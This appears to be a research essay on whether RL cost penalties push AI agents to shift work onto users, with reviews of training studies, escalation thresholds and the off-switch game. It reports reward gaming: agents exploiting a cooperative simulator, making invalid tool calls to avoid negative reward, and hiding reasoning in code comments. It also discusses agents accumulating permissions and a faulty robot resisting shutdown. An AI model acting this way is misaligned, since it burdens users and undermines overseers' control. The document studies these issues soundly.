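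Even without a user, an agent can hand off some work by leaving it for whoever reviews its output. The reviewer doesn't have to be present or agree to this, because their work starts after the attempt is scored. A coding agent that skips an explanation or leaves a confusing workaround in place saves tokens and may still pass the tests. Broader tests make this harder, but someone still has to deal with whatever the tests don't cover.

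Simulated users meet more of the conditions. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The agent often received a deliberately vague request while the simulated user could see the precise version, so many questions were worth asking. Before training, the model already asked at least one question in about half of the vague tasks, so training had plenty of questions to reinforce or discourage.

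The researchers subtracted 0.1 from the agent's reward for each question that the simulated user had to think about and could not answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require real work, such as inspecting the code. When they removed these penalties, the agent came to rely more on the user. By their account, only two of the four reinforcement-learning set-ups with simulated users that they compared, including their own, scored the quality of the interaction as well as the result.

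Even so, their reward had no penalty on tokens or tool calls. Chen and colleagues penalized tool calls but did not include a user. A developer who combined the two designs and left out the penalty on the user's effort would meet every condition, provided the simulated user was cooperative. Such training would still limit length, as Sun and colleagues' experiments did, and the limit can also act like a penalty because an agent that reaches it before finishing fails.

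Training on live users is another way to meet the first condition. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* describes updating its coding model from interactions with customers. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not punish it for code it never wrote. Cursor noticed the edit rate falling and changed the reward. The incentive was to avoid penalties for bad edits, so this case is not evidence about cost penalties. It does show that a commercial model can learn while a person is present and can be asked for input.

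Real people may refuse, but this gives them limited protection, because an agent with access to the log can ask first and read the log itself if the user says no. In the log example, a refusal then costs the agent only the 5 cents it spent on the request, so asking first scores higher on average than reading the log straight away, as long as more than one user in eight complies. If a refusal made the attempt fail, users would have to comply about 92 per cent of the time for asking to score higher.

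When the person's job is difficult, a handoff can lower the success rate by enough to outweigh the agent's savings. In the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1's success rate fell by 18 percentage points when it had to guide a customer. At the penalty in the log example, a handoff would have to save the agent 90 cents to make up for this, but the agent's entire share of such a task cost about 9 cents. The penalty would therefore have to be much larger to favour talking people through repairs than to favour asking them to paste logs, although newer models may lose less when they guide someone.

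An agent may also never discover that asking the user would lower its penalty. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with tools made very few attempts without them, so the researchers required at least two of every sixteen attempts to use no tools. Requests to users could be just as rare. If a model asks in one attempt out of a hundred, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts will include a request. A model that learned from many support conversations may ask much more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce the habit.

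### The economics of rewarding part of a job

Economists studied a closely related problem long before language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills, because standardised tests do not measure them.

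In their model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. For a worker who does not mind risk, and who would put some effort into the unmeasured task without being paid extra for it, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2 \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and $B_2$ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's own cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The employer should therefore pay what the measured work is worth, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If it displaces enough, the best rate is zero or negative.

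Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of this for a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some effort on these unmeasured qualities. The best contract that is linear in the measurement pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, because any bonus would draw all of the contractor's effort towards the deadline.

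A similar calculation applies to an agent. Each cent it saves is worth one cent, minus any human cost the saving causes. In the log example, saving 35 cents costs the user 600, or about 17 cents for every cent saved. Most savings under a penalty may come from cutting waste, such as a web search to solve an elementary sum, and these cost nobody anything. But if more than about 6 per cent of the savings came from handoffs as lopsided as the log request, the extra human cost would exceed the total savings.

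The parallel is limited because their worker neglects part of the job, whereas the agent gives part of it to somebody else. The contractor result also requires that the unmeasured work is indispensable and that the contractor is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. A few minutes of a user's time matter, but they rarely determine whether the whole task was worth doing.

Still, a developer could use the model to find options when human effort is hard to measure. Setting $\lambda$ to zero, which corresponds to the fixed wage, would remove the reward for handing over the log, but also any pressure to avoid needless tool calls. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that an employer can restrict competing activities instead of changing the pay. For an agent, that could mean a rule against asking the user for files it has permission to read. If the developer can estimate the user's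 time, the penalty could include that too.

### What this implies about seeking resources

Drexler favoured strong pressure to economise as a safeguard. But if a cost penalty leaves out people's time, stronger pressure also increases the agent's reward for using that time. A model can learn to do this without planning to acquire anything, since GRPO only makes the tokens in better-scoring attempts more likely. An agent's repeated requests for help are therefore weak evidence of a general drive to gain resources.

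Most handoffs also look different from the behaviour described in formal work on power-seeking, where an optimal agent tends to keep its options open. The six minutes the user spends getting the log into the conversation leave the agent with nothing extra to use later. Handing a decision to a person may even reduce the agent's control over the outcome.

Some requests do leave an agent with more resources or access than it had before. It might ask for a password, standing permission to make purchases, or a $40-a-month server so that it doesn't have to rewrite a database query. If these requests save tool calls and the reward ignores the money and access involved, training could favour them for the same reason it favours asking for the log. The agent could then gradually accumulate permissions out of habit. This would be a safety concern even if the agent had no plan to use them, because it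 would still have them if it made a serious mistake or somebody else took control of it.

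## What training experiments show so far

Nobody appears to have tested this whole mechanism, but researchers have tested parts of it. Some have trained agents that can ask a simulated user questions, and others have penalised tool calls and recorded what the agents did instead. Sun and colleagues came closest to testing cost shifting by training agents both with and without a penalty for user effort.

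### A simulated user that grades each question

Their environment, UserVille, adapts two benchmarks. In a version of SWE-Bench, the agent reads a bug report and names the functions that need to change. In BrowseComp-Plus, it answers a difficult factual question by searching a fixed set of documents. Making the requests vague cut the average bug report from 194 words to 11 and the average research question from 97 to 18. GPT-5-Nano played the user, whom the agent could question through a tool called `ask_user`.

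The simulated user graded each question by the effort needed to answer it. Low-effort questions could be answered from the precise version of the request. The agent received a penalty only for medium-effort questions, which the user could not answer, and high-effort questions, which would require real work. For the research tasks, the criteria separated questions about what the user wanted from questions about facts the agent should have found. High-effort questions are therefore fairly similar to the request for the server log.

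The reward was the sum of three terms.

| Term | Adds | Subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The score for the answer | Nothing |
| Effort | 0.05 if every question was low-effort | 0.1 for each medium-effort question, 0.5 for each high-effort one |
| Preferences | 0.05 if the agent followed the user's preference | An amount that depends on the preference |

Each simulated user had a preference about questions, such as answering only multiple-choice questions or wanting none at all. Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, a 36-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO and groups of eight attempts. They clipped each reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing attempts, so once an attempt's reward had dropped to 0, further demands on the user did not lower it.

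### What happened without the effort term

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model with parts of the reward missing, then measured how many sessions were low-effort for the user.

| Reward used in training | Software: low-effort sessions | Software: task score | Research: low-effort sessions | Research: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.70% | 38.59 | 37.60% | 18.20 |
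| Task only | 42.45% | 56.77 | 39.60% | 25.45 |
| Task and preferences | 37.75% | 53.35 | 44.79% | 23.00 |
| Task and effort | 87.15% | 55.48 | 47.42% | 26.60 |
| All three | 75.55% | 56.26 | 47.69% | 26.63 |

On the software tasks, the share of low-effort sessions fell slightly when the reward covered only the task, and by about 6 percentage points when it left out only the term for user effort. On the research tasks, the share rose in both cases. Leaving the user's effort out of the reward therefore did not reliably make sessions more demanding for the user.

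Even the drops in the share of low-effort sessions are hard to interpret. Each session gets the grade of its most demanding question, but it also counts as high-effort if the agent answers a vague request wrongly without asking anything, since the user will have to find and fix the mistake. A model could therefore score worse either by asking more demanding questions or by asking less and guessing more. In the task-only run, accuracy on the software tasks rose by 18 points, which should have reduced wrong guesses and raised the share of low-effort sessions. Instead, the share fell by 1.25 points. More demanding questions would explain this, but the drop is small enough that a second training run might have reversed it.

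The number of questions is better evidence. With all three terms, the average rose during training from about 0.5 to 1.2 questions per session, and most of the added questions were low-effort. Medium-effort questions rose at first and then fell, while high-effort questions stayed negligible. Without the effort term, medium- and high-effort questions both kept increasing, and Sun and colleagues describe the resulting model as "lazy and unfocused".

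The effect was larger in their preliminary runs. With no bonus or penalty for effort, the agent asked an average of 4.65 questions, of which the researchers classed 2.39 as good. Adding the penalties cut the total to 0.81, eliminating nearly all the bad questions but also 70 per cent of the good ones. The small bonus then raised the number of good questions to 1.02.

These results suggest that an agent can learn to rely on the user when the reward doesn't penalize user effort, even if it doesn't penalize the agent's use of its own resources either. However, the reward also included a preference term. One of the twelve preferences used in training was for at least three questions, with a full point deducted for each question short of that, while other preferences discouraged asking. The version trained without the effort term kept all of these incentives, so its extra questions may not have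 come from pursuing task success alone.

Sun and colleagues also argue that agents without the effort term waste questions on things that aren't blocking their progress, and that this can hurt their work. The task scores only partly support this. Removing only the effort term lowered scores by about 3 points on each benchmark, but the agent trained on the task alone had the highest score on the software tasks.

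Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried three of the models in 300 sessions. The agent trained with all three terms asked at least one question in 98 per cent of its sessions, compared with 35 per cent for the baselines, and participants thought the number of questions was about right 79 per cent of the time. But it asked more high-effort questions than the baselines, as well as more low-effort ones. Some participants complained of generic or excessive questions, or of an agent that went in circles when they could not supply a detail. Sun and colleagues put part of this down to the gap between simulated and real effort, which limits how well a training penalty on human effort can work.

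### Other agents that learned to lean on users

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that exploited a cooperative simulated user during preliminary training. The agent quickly learned to repeat vague questions, such as whether the user had anything to add. The simulator responded to each one by revealing the next part of its hidden instructions, which left the user to work out what the agent needed to know. A real user would probably have tired of the question sooner. The researchers then trained the agent with a stricter simulator.

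When Cursor trained its model on live customers, the model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and a similar problem arose with tool calls. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then brought no negative reward. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In both cases, the model moved towards behaviour that the reward did not penalise, although neither case involved a penalty on the agent's own costs.

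Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) rewarded questions directly in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* because the agents they tested asked too little. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 points for each question about a genuine gap in its instructions and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it uncovered. On tasks held back from training, its questions became more accurate, it found more of the gaps, and it passed more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. The experiment shows that training can improve an agent's judgement about asking. However, the agent could not find or guess the missing facts by itself, so useful questions were almost always necessary, and the agent had no opportunity to earn reward by asking for something it could have looked up.

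A cruder bonus had less effect in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which gave a small model an extra reward of 0.1 for asking about missing information. 36 per cent of the bonuses went to routine questions after the user's opening message, and the bonus changed the training signal in only 6.6 per cent of groups.

### Penalties on tool calls

There is much better evidence that agents respond to a penalty on tools. Chen and colleagues, who penalised calls mainly on easy questions, multiplied the reward for an answer by

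$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c-c_{\min})}$$

Here $d$ is the share of failed attempts at the question, $c$ is the number of tool calls, $c_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 1, as in the main experiments, and 14 of 16 attempts correct, an attempt that makes one call more than the minimum keeps 45 per cent of its reward. If only two attempts are correct, it keeps 92 per cent.

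Nearly all the reduction in tool calls came from questions that called for searching. On those questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty averaged 2.08 calls, compared with 2.87 after standard GRPO training, and its answers were better. On mathematics problems, it made about one call with either training method. Removing the penalty from the method raised calls on one set of search questions from 1.99 to 3.49 but barely changed calls on a set of mathematics problems.

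*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a bigger reduction, also in a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding an efficiency term to the reward cut the number of turns with tool calls from 6.83 to 2.77, with comparable accuracy.

Chen and colleagues warn that a heavy penalty early in training may cause an agent to stop exploring tools and learn to avoid them altogether. In their experiments, accuracy fell when they set $\beta$ too high.

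Agents can make too many calls when a reward encourages calls and does not penalize needless ones. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent trained with such a reward made 18.33 calls per question, where 3.15 would have been enough. It used up its budget without answering in 97 per cent of attempts. Agents trained with rewards that also accounted for unnecessary calls stayed within 0.1 of the right number. The result shows how much agents can overuse a resource when nothing discourages them, but this reward encouraged the calls themselves. An ordinary reward for success would encourage questions to a user only if they helped the agent succeed.

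Tool use can fall during training even without a penalty, so an experiment on cost penalties needs a comparison run without one to show that the penalty caused the fall. In *ParaVT* (2026), a video analysis agent went from 2.5 tool calls to none within seven training steps, with no penalty on tools. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes the same kind of collapse in agents that examine images, whose accuracy improved as they stopped using their tools.

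Agents may also move work between parts of their own output. While training Composer 2, Cursor found that the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor does not explain why. Its penalty weights reasoning tokens and tool-call tokens separately, so if reasoning tokens had the higher weight, moving reasoning into comments would have reduced the penalty. The behavior could equally have had another cause.

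### When the alternative is a person

The agents that Chen and colleagues trained could replace a tool call only with their own reasoning. This limited how much they could gain by making fewer tool calls, since an agent that skips a search it needs will probably get the answer wrong and lose the reward for success. A cooperative user weakens that limit, because the agent can get the answer from the user instead of searching.

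Chen and colleagues' agents made fewer calls, used fewer tokens and still got more answers right, so most of the calls they dropped must have been unnecessary. If the agents had asked a user to search instead, the logs of calls and tokens would have looked much the same, even though a person would have done the searching.

The tool experiments show that penalizing an agent for using a resource can change how often the agent uses it. They don't show whether asking a person, who may refuse or take an hour to reply, would be attractive enough to the agent and happen often enough during training to replace using a tool.

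### The combination that nobody has tested

As of October 2026, no published training run appears to penalize an agent only for its own costs while letting it ask the user questions without penalty.

*PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, has almost the opposite reward. Each question to the person has a price, and the robot's own work has none. In Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, agents could talk to a simulated user, search for information or submit an answer. One of the scoring rules discounts rewards that arrive later:

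$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the reward on turn $j$ and $\gamma$ is at most 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a success worth 1 point counts as 0.9 on the second turn and 0.66 on the fifth. A question to the user and a search both take one turn, so this rule would favour asking whenever one question could replace several searches. It charges for the question too, but at the same rate whether the answer takes the user a second or an hour.

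| Training design | Agent's costs in the reward | Someone to ask | Person's effort in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Tool calls | No | Does not apply |
| Composer 2 | Tokens, tool calls and turns | No tool for asking | No |
| Sun and colleagues, all three terms | None | Yes | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, task only | None | Yes | No |
| *PACT* | None | Yes | A price per question |
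| Qian and colleagues, with discounting | Every turn | Yes | Same as any other turn |
| The untested combination | Tokens or tool calls | Yes | No |

Developers would not have to change much to create the missing combination. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a coding agent that, when its attempt succeeds, loses reward for text it generates beyond a set allowance. Tool output does not count. If a developer had the agent talk to a user, the user's replies would presumably not count either. Before applying the penalty, FrogNano's training discards groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed, which is one protection against the magnification that GRPO can cause.

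### An experiment that could settle the question

UserVille already has most of the necessary parts. Each task would leave out two facts the agent needs. The agent could find one with a few tool calls, but the user would need several minutes to find it by hand. Only the user would know the other. The simulated user would supply either fact on request, and the environment would record how long a person would take to answer, based on timings from real people.

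The researchers would then train the same model on the same tasks with four rewards.

| | User's effort is free | User's effort is charged |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's resources are free** | Success only | Success minus human cost |
| **Agent's resources are charged** | Success minus agent cost | Success minus both costs |

The main comparison is between the two rewards in the left-hand column, which differ only in the penalty on the agent. The researchers would count *avoidable requests*, for the fact the agent could have looked up, separately from *necessary requests*, for the fact only the user knew. They would also record the agent's spending, the user's minutes, the number of wrong answers, and the total cost including repairs. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a question was avoidable, but here the task design would determine that in advance.

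| If the penalty on the agent ... | Avoidable requests | Necessary requests | User's minutes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| causes cost shifting | Rise | Little change | Rise | Rises |
| causes silent guessing | Fall | Fall | Fall, until repairs begin | Rises if errors are expensive |
| only removes waste | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| adds nothing to the pull of a free user | High with or without it | Little change | High with or without it | Little change, or a small fall |

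An agent penalized for using tokens may guess silently instead of asking the user, because a question also uses tokens. *HMPO* (2026) warns that simple length penalties can lead models to give answers that are too short and wrong. The prediction that agents will demand more of users when user effort carries no penalty is based on Sun and colleagues' results, in which demanding questions increased even without any penalty on the agent.

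If the penalty on the agent causes cost shifting, avoidable requests should fall again under the reward that also penalizes use of the user's time. To test whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the penalty's effect, researchers could repeat the runs without it. If a tiny penalty increases avoidable requests only when the division is in place, magnification is probably responsible.

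A null result would mean little if the model never tried asking, so in every arm, a few attempts in each group should include a request. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they forced some attempts to avoid tools. The simulated user should not volunteer facts in reply to vague questions, and its behaviour should vary. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that agents trained with a very predictable simulator earned higher rewards in training while their real competence declined.

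Detecting a rise in avoidable requests from 5 to 8 per cent of tasks would take roughly 1,050 test tasks per arm, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. Each arm would also need several training runs, since two runs with the same reward can produce agents that behave differently. A final round with real people would test whether they comply as readily as the simulated user and whether the requests take them as long as predicted.

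## When an agent should hand a decision or step to a person

In an experiment, researchers can decide beforehand which facts only the user knows. An agent doing real work has to judge at each step whether a person could contribute something, and whether the contribution would be worth their effort.

The person may know something the agent doesn't (which of two hotels they would prefer), be able to do something it can't (restart the phone in their hand), or have authority it lacks (to spend their employer's money).

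### Treating people as tools that an agent can call

In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system around nearly the same grounds. The agent runs the job and calls on a person much as it would call a search engine. Beforehand, the person fills in a questionnaire, which the system turns into a three-part profile.

| Part of the profile | What it covers | When the agent should call the person |
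|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Judgement, creativity, action in the physical world | A step needs one of these |
| Information | Expertise, private facts, preferences | The agent cannot get the information itself |
| Authority | Which decisions need the person's approval, and what the agent may share | A step needs permission, or someone to take responsibility |

The agent splits the task into smaller and smaller steps, then assigns each one to itself or to the person according to their relative strengths.

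Tang and colleagues tested Human Tool on 32 people. Half planned trips within a budget and half outlined stories. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with a baseline system in which the user directed the work. Both systems used GPT-4o and the same software tools.

| | Human Tool | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans: accuracy | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Stories: score from a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
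| Stories: share of comparisons won, by human raters | 61% | 37% |
| Stories: mental effort that users reported | 70.6 | 87.9 |

Mental effort also fell in travel planning, but the drop was not statistically significant. Users rated Human Tool as easier to use on both tasks. In the logs, most of its requests to users were about real choices, such as a trade-off between cost and comfort, and few were for routine confirmations.

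Well-chosen handoffs should produce better work for no more effort. However, Human Tool also guided users through the task step by step and encouraged them, which may account for much of the improvement. Every session had the same time limit, so the study could not show whether the system saved time. Some participants also felt "carried along" by its guidance.

The three categories identify what a person could add, but the agent also needs a way to compare the value of that help with the effort of giving it. Someone might have slightly better judgement about restaurants than the agent and still not want to spend twenty minutes choosing one.

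### Weighing an error against a person's time

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simple rule for when an agent should act on its own prediction and when it should escalate, meaning pass the decision to a person. Escalating costs $c_l$, the value of the person's labour. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong, where $c_w$ is larger than $c_l$.

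If the agent has probability $p$ of being right, acting costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

$$c_l < (1-p)c_w, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

If escalating takes $5 worth of a person's time and an error would cost $20, the agent should escalate whenever its confidence is below 75 per cent. If an error would cost $100, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. The rule works only if the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. An overconfident agent acts when it should ask, and an underconfident one asks people unnecessarily. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost increases with the size of the bias in either direction.

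They then measured when eight language models escalate. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each question came with a statistical hint and its accuracy, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. After predicting, the model chose whether to act or escalate.

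The researchers varied the accuracy of the hint to estimate each model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below shows how bad an error would have to be, under their rule, for that threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it, as a multiple of labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
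| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The prompts did not mention any costs, so a threshold of 53 per cent is no more correct than one of 92 per cent. A threshold above 100 per cent is harder to defend, because it means the model would usually escalate even when it was certain to be right. Such a threshold comes from extending a straight line fitted to the results, so its exact value means little. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini were 38 points apart.

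Because of these differences, an agent's raw rate of requests is poor evidence of cost shifting. One model may ask five times as often as another for reasons unrelated to any training penalty on tokens. Several of the models are well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The models' confidence was unreliable too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 66 per cent of the 304 combinations of model and question type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 per cent and an actual accuracy of 78 per cent, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

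The researchers added a sentence telling the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should act only if it is more than 75 per cent sure it is right. This helped the models choose the better option more often if they were also allowed to reason.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
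| Extra reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made almost every decision correctly, including on film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

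But this mostly shows that a model can learn to do the calculation when it is given the inputs. Without the hints, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and used that instead. Its decisions were still right about 84 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 to 68 per cent at a cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters most. An agent searching a shared drive or repairing a server rarely gets a reliable figure for its own accuracy, and usually has to guess what the user's time is worth as well.

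### Adding the agent's costs and a discount on the person's

The rule assumes that acting costs the agent nothing and that human labour counts in full. Cost shifting arises when both assumptions are false, so the rule needs two more terms. The extension below, which does not come from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, adds them.

Let $c_a$ be what the agent spends if it does the step itself, and let $\mu$ be the weight on human cost. Acting now costs $c_a + (1-p)c_w$, and handing over counts as $\mu c_l$. The agent hands over when

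$$p < 1 - \frac{\mu c_l - c_a}{c_w}$$

With $c_l = 5$, $c_w = 20$ and $c_a = 1$, all in dollars, the threshold depends on $\mu$ as follows.

| Weight on human cost (μ) | Threshold | What the agent does when it is 95 per cent confident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Acts |
| 0.5 | 0.925 | Acts |
| 0.2 | 1 | Hands over |

When the person's time gets full weight, the threshold is 0.80, up from 0.75 under the original rule, because a handoff saves the agent a dollar. That increase is legitimate because the dollar is a real cost. Any further increase comes from discounting the person's time. At $\mu = 0.2$, the agent hands over if it has any doubt, and below that it hands over even when it is certain.

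When the agent is 95 per cent confident, acting costs $2 on average, made up of $1 for its work and $1 for the risk of an error. Handing over costs $5, but the agent counts only $1 of that when $\mu$ is 0.2, so it hands over and the task costs $3 more on average than if it had acted. With these numbers, every handoff above 80 per cent confidence raises the total cost, and the waste grows from nothing at 80 per cent to $4 at 100 per cent.

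The formula assumes that the person always answers, is always right, and takes over the step completely. If the person is right with probability $q$, the threshold becomes

$$q - \frac{\mu c_l - c_a}{c_w}$$

When the person is right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold at full weight falls from 0.80 to 0.70. An agent that overestimates how often its user is right will ask too often, even if it values their time correctly. If the agent still has to do some work after asking, such as reading a pasted log, $c_a$ should include only the work that asking saves it.

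The formula also counts the full cost of errors against the agent, although the person may be the one who repairs them. If the same discount applies to $c_w$, the threshold at $\mu = 0.5$ is 0.85 instead of 0.925, because the agent now discounts mistakes as well as interruptions. The threshold still reaches 1 at $\mu = 0.2$, because an agent that is certain expects no errors and compares only its own one dollar with the discounted value of the person's five dollars.

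Somebody also has to choose a value for $c_l$, and a person's hourly wage may be too low. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) complain that systems ignore the welfare of the people they assign work to. They cite ride-hailing and logistics, where research links management by software to stress and health risks. Six one-minute interruptions may also bother someone far more than one six-minute interruption, although both use the same paid time.

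### Why permission is different from confidence

Under these rules, an agent has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. This makes sense when it is asking for a fact or a better judgement, but not when it is asking for permission, which it may need even if it can predict the answer.

Suppose an agent could avoid rewriting a database query by buying a $40-a-month server. It might be 99.9 per cent sure that the manager would approve, which would meet the threshold for buying the server without asking. But asking gives the manager a chance to refuse for reasons the agent doesn't know about, and approval makes the manager responsible for the expense. An employee who bought the server on the same evidence would have exceeded their authority, even if the manager would have said yes.

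It is tempting to fix this by treating an unauthorised act as a very expensive error. However, the rule multiplies $c_w$ by the chance that the agent is wrong, and a purchase without permission is unauthorised even if the agent chose the right server. The cost would need its own term, $u$, which applies whenever the agent acts without permission:

$$p < 1 - \frac{\mu c_l - c_a - u}{c_w}$$

A large $u$ would make the agent ask in nearly every case. But $u$ can still be outweighed, so the agent would go ahead if the manager were on holiday and hard enough to reach. A cleaner design settles permission first. The agent then chooses only among actions it is already authorized to take, and uses the threshold to decide which of those are worth a person's time.

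Strict permissions can also cause problems. Almost any owner would be annoyed if an agent let a website go down because nobody was awake to approve a $5 charge. Owners can avoid most such cases by giving the agent authority in advance, for a stated purpose and up to a set limit, as they would for an employee on a night shift.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible acts, such as making financial trades, deleting databases and emailing outsiders, need stricter controls on authority than work that someone can undo, such as drafting an email. The threshold rule partly explains why, because an error that nobody can reverse is usually expensive. If a wrongly deleted database would cost $10,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold at full weight is 0.9996. No agent can judge its own accuracy that finely, and GPT-5-mini's estimates were off by as much as 38 percentage points.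 A fixed requirement to ask a person before irreversible acts is therefore safer than relying on the calculation.

It is often unclear whether a model escalates because it is unsure or because the decision belongs to someone else. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of the models moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and the models escalated 68 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to appropriate uncertainty, but the models may just as well have learned in training that people should make such choices.

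### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers have tried to show that uncertainty alone can give an agent reason to defer to people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is.

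Let $U$ be the action's value to the human, with 0 for switching off, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows the action. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U], 0\}$$

The first term is the value the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the value it expects from the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that the human blocks an action exactly when it would harm them. $\Delta$ is positive whenever the robot believes that the action could be either good or bad.

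For example, suppose the robot gives an action a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −40. Acting at once is worth 5 on average, while waiting is worth 9 because the human blocks the action in the bad case. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone, even though it is fairly sure the action is good.

The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human in this example chose at random, waiting would be worth 2.5 and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. A designer also cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty would be too inefficient to be useful because it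 would wait so often.

The robot defers because the human's choice gives it information, so how reliably it defers depends on how accurate its beliefs are about what the human wants. This is the main objection to the game as a model of safe behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which there is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function. The faulty robot carries on when told to shut down, because its reward function ranks carrying on higher whatever the human wants. The resulting loss is rare, but large enough that no human strategy has a positive expected value.

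When Carey instead hard-coded the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, there was again a strategy with a positive expected value. The override was incomplete because a faulty robot might avoid situations in which the human could use the override. Still, his example supports enforcing human authority outside the agent's judgement. For example, a payment system that rejects any charge the user has not confirmed works no matter how confident the agent is.

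The original game also leaves out the effort of answering. If the human's answer subtracted 5 from the payoff in the numerical example, waiting would be worth only 4 and the robot would act. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove more generally that when messages carry a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, and an uncertain robot defers only when the expected benefit covers the penalty. They conclude that someone who values the off switch should not penalise messages.

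Their advice is hard to combine with preventing cost shifting. An agent has reason to ask for too much if there is no penalty for using human effort, but penalizing every message also gives it reason to skip requests for permission. A developer could avoid this by penalizing requests in general and exempting approvals the agent is obliged to seek.

A person's answer may also be less useful than the game assumes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where the human and the AI system know different things. In one, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs.

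| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

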